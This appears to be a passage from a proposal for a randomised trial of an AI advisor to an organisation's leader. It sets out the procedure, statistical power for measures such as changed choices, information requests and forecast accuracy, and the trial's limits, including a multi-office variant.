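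5. She may ask for more information, and the aide logs each request. Then she records her final choice and a second set of forecasts.
6. Reviewers who don't know the outcome, or which memo she read, score her first and final choices.

The extra memo makes her reconsider every decision, so a difference between the two groups can't come from reconsidering alone. If she insists on opening a sealed response, the decision still counts in the group the draw assigned it to. Otherwise she could undo the randomisation by opening the responses whenever she was worried.

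The table shows roughly how large an effect would have to be for 40 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Measure | Smallest effect the trial would probably detect |
|---|---|
| How often she changes her choice | A rise from 10% of decisions to about 50% |
| Requests for more information | A fall from six per decision to about three |
| Reviewers' scores | A gain of about 0.55 standard deviations |
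| Forecasts | A gain of about 0.05 in the Brier score |
| Results of the decisions | A rise from 50% successful to about 90% |

The trial would show whether the AI had strongly influenced her and whether she had largely stopped asking questions. The figure for requests assumes a standard deviation of three.

An ordinary comparison of two groups of 20 decisions could detect only a gain of about 0.9 standard deviations. If the reviewers score the decision-maker's first choice as well as her final one, much of the variation between easy and hard decisions can be removed. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores, the detectable gain falls to 0.55. That is still about four times the 0.14 advantage that Csaszar and colleagues found for AI business plans, and detecting a gain that small would take about 580 decisions. The aide would also have to remove any AI-written text from the reviewers'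 files, or the reviewers might reward her for a better memo instead of a better choice.

For the forecasts, the evaluator scores the leader's first and second answers for the option she finally took, and checks whether they improved more after the AI's response than after the staff memo. There are 200 such questions, but the five about each decision partly share a cause. If the correlation between them is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 111 independent questions. If revising a forecast typically changes its score by 0.1 in either direction, the trial could detect a gain of 0.05. That is nearly as large as the 0.06 by which superforecasters beat other volunteers in their first year, so the trial could easily miss a modest but valuable improvement. The sealed responses also let the evaluator compare the AI's forecasts with the leader's first ones in all 40 decisions.

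The results of the decisions would show almost nothing, especially about whether the advice had changed the risk of a rare disaster. The trial also couldn't show how the leader would use the AI in a crisis, because emergencies are exempt.

The leader may be reluctant to change a choice she has already written down, so the AI could have more influence in an office where she reads its advice first. She will also adapt over the 40 decisions, and a trial with only one leader can't separate what the AI taught her from what she would have learned anyway. The office would have to use the same version of the model throughout, which might be outdated by the end.

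Several offices could run the trial together. Fifteen offices with 40 decisions each would provide 600 decisions, enough to detect a gain of 0.14 if the advice affected every leader equally. They could also follow the schedule that Wang and Baiocchi propose, in which some offices always use the AI, some never use it, and others start or stop partway through. But if leaders differ as much as the Kenyan owners did, the average effect across 15 offices could be close to zero even though the advice helped some leaders and harmed others.
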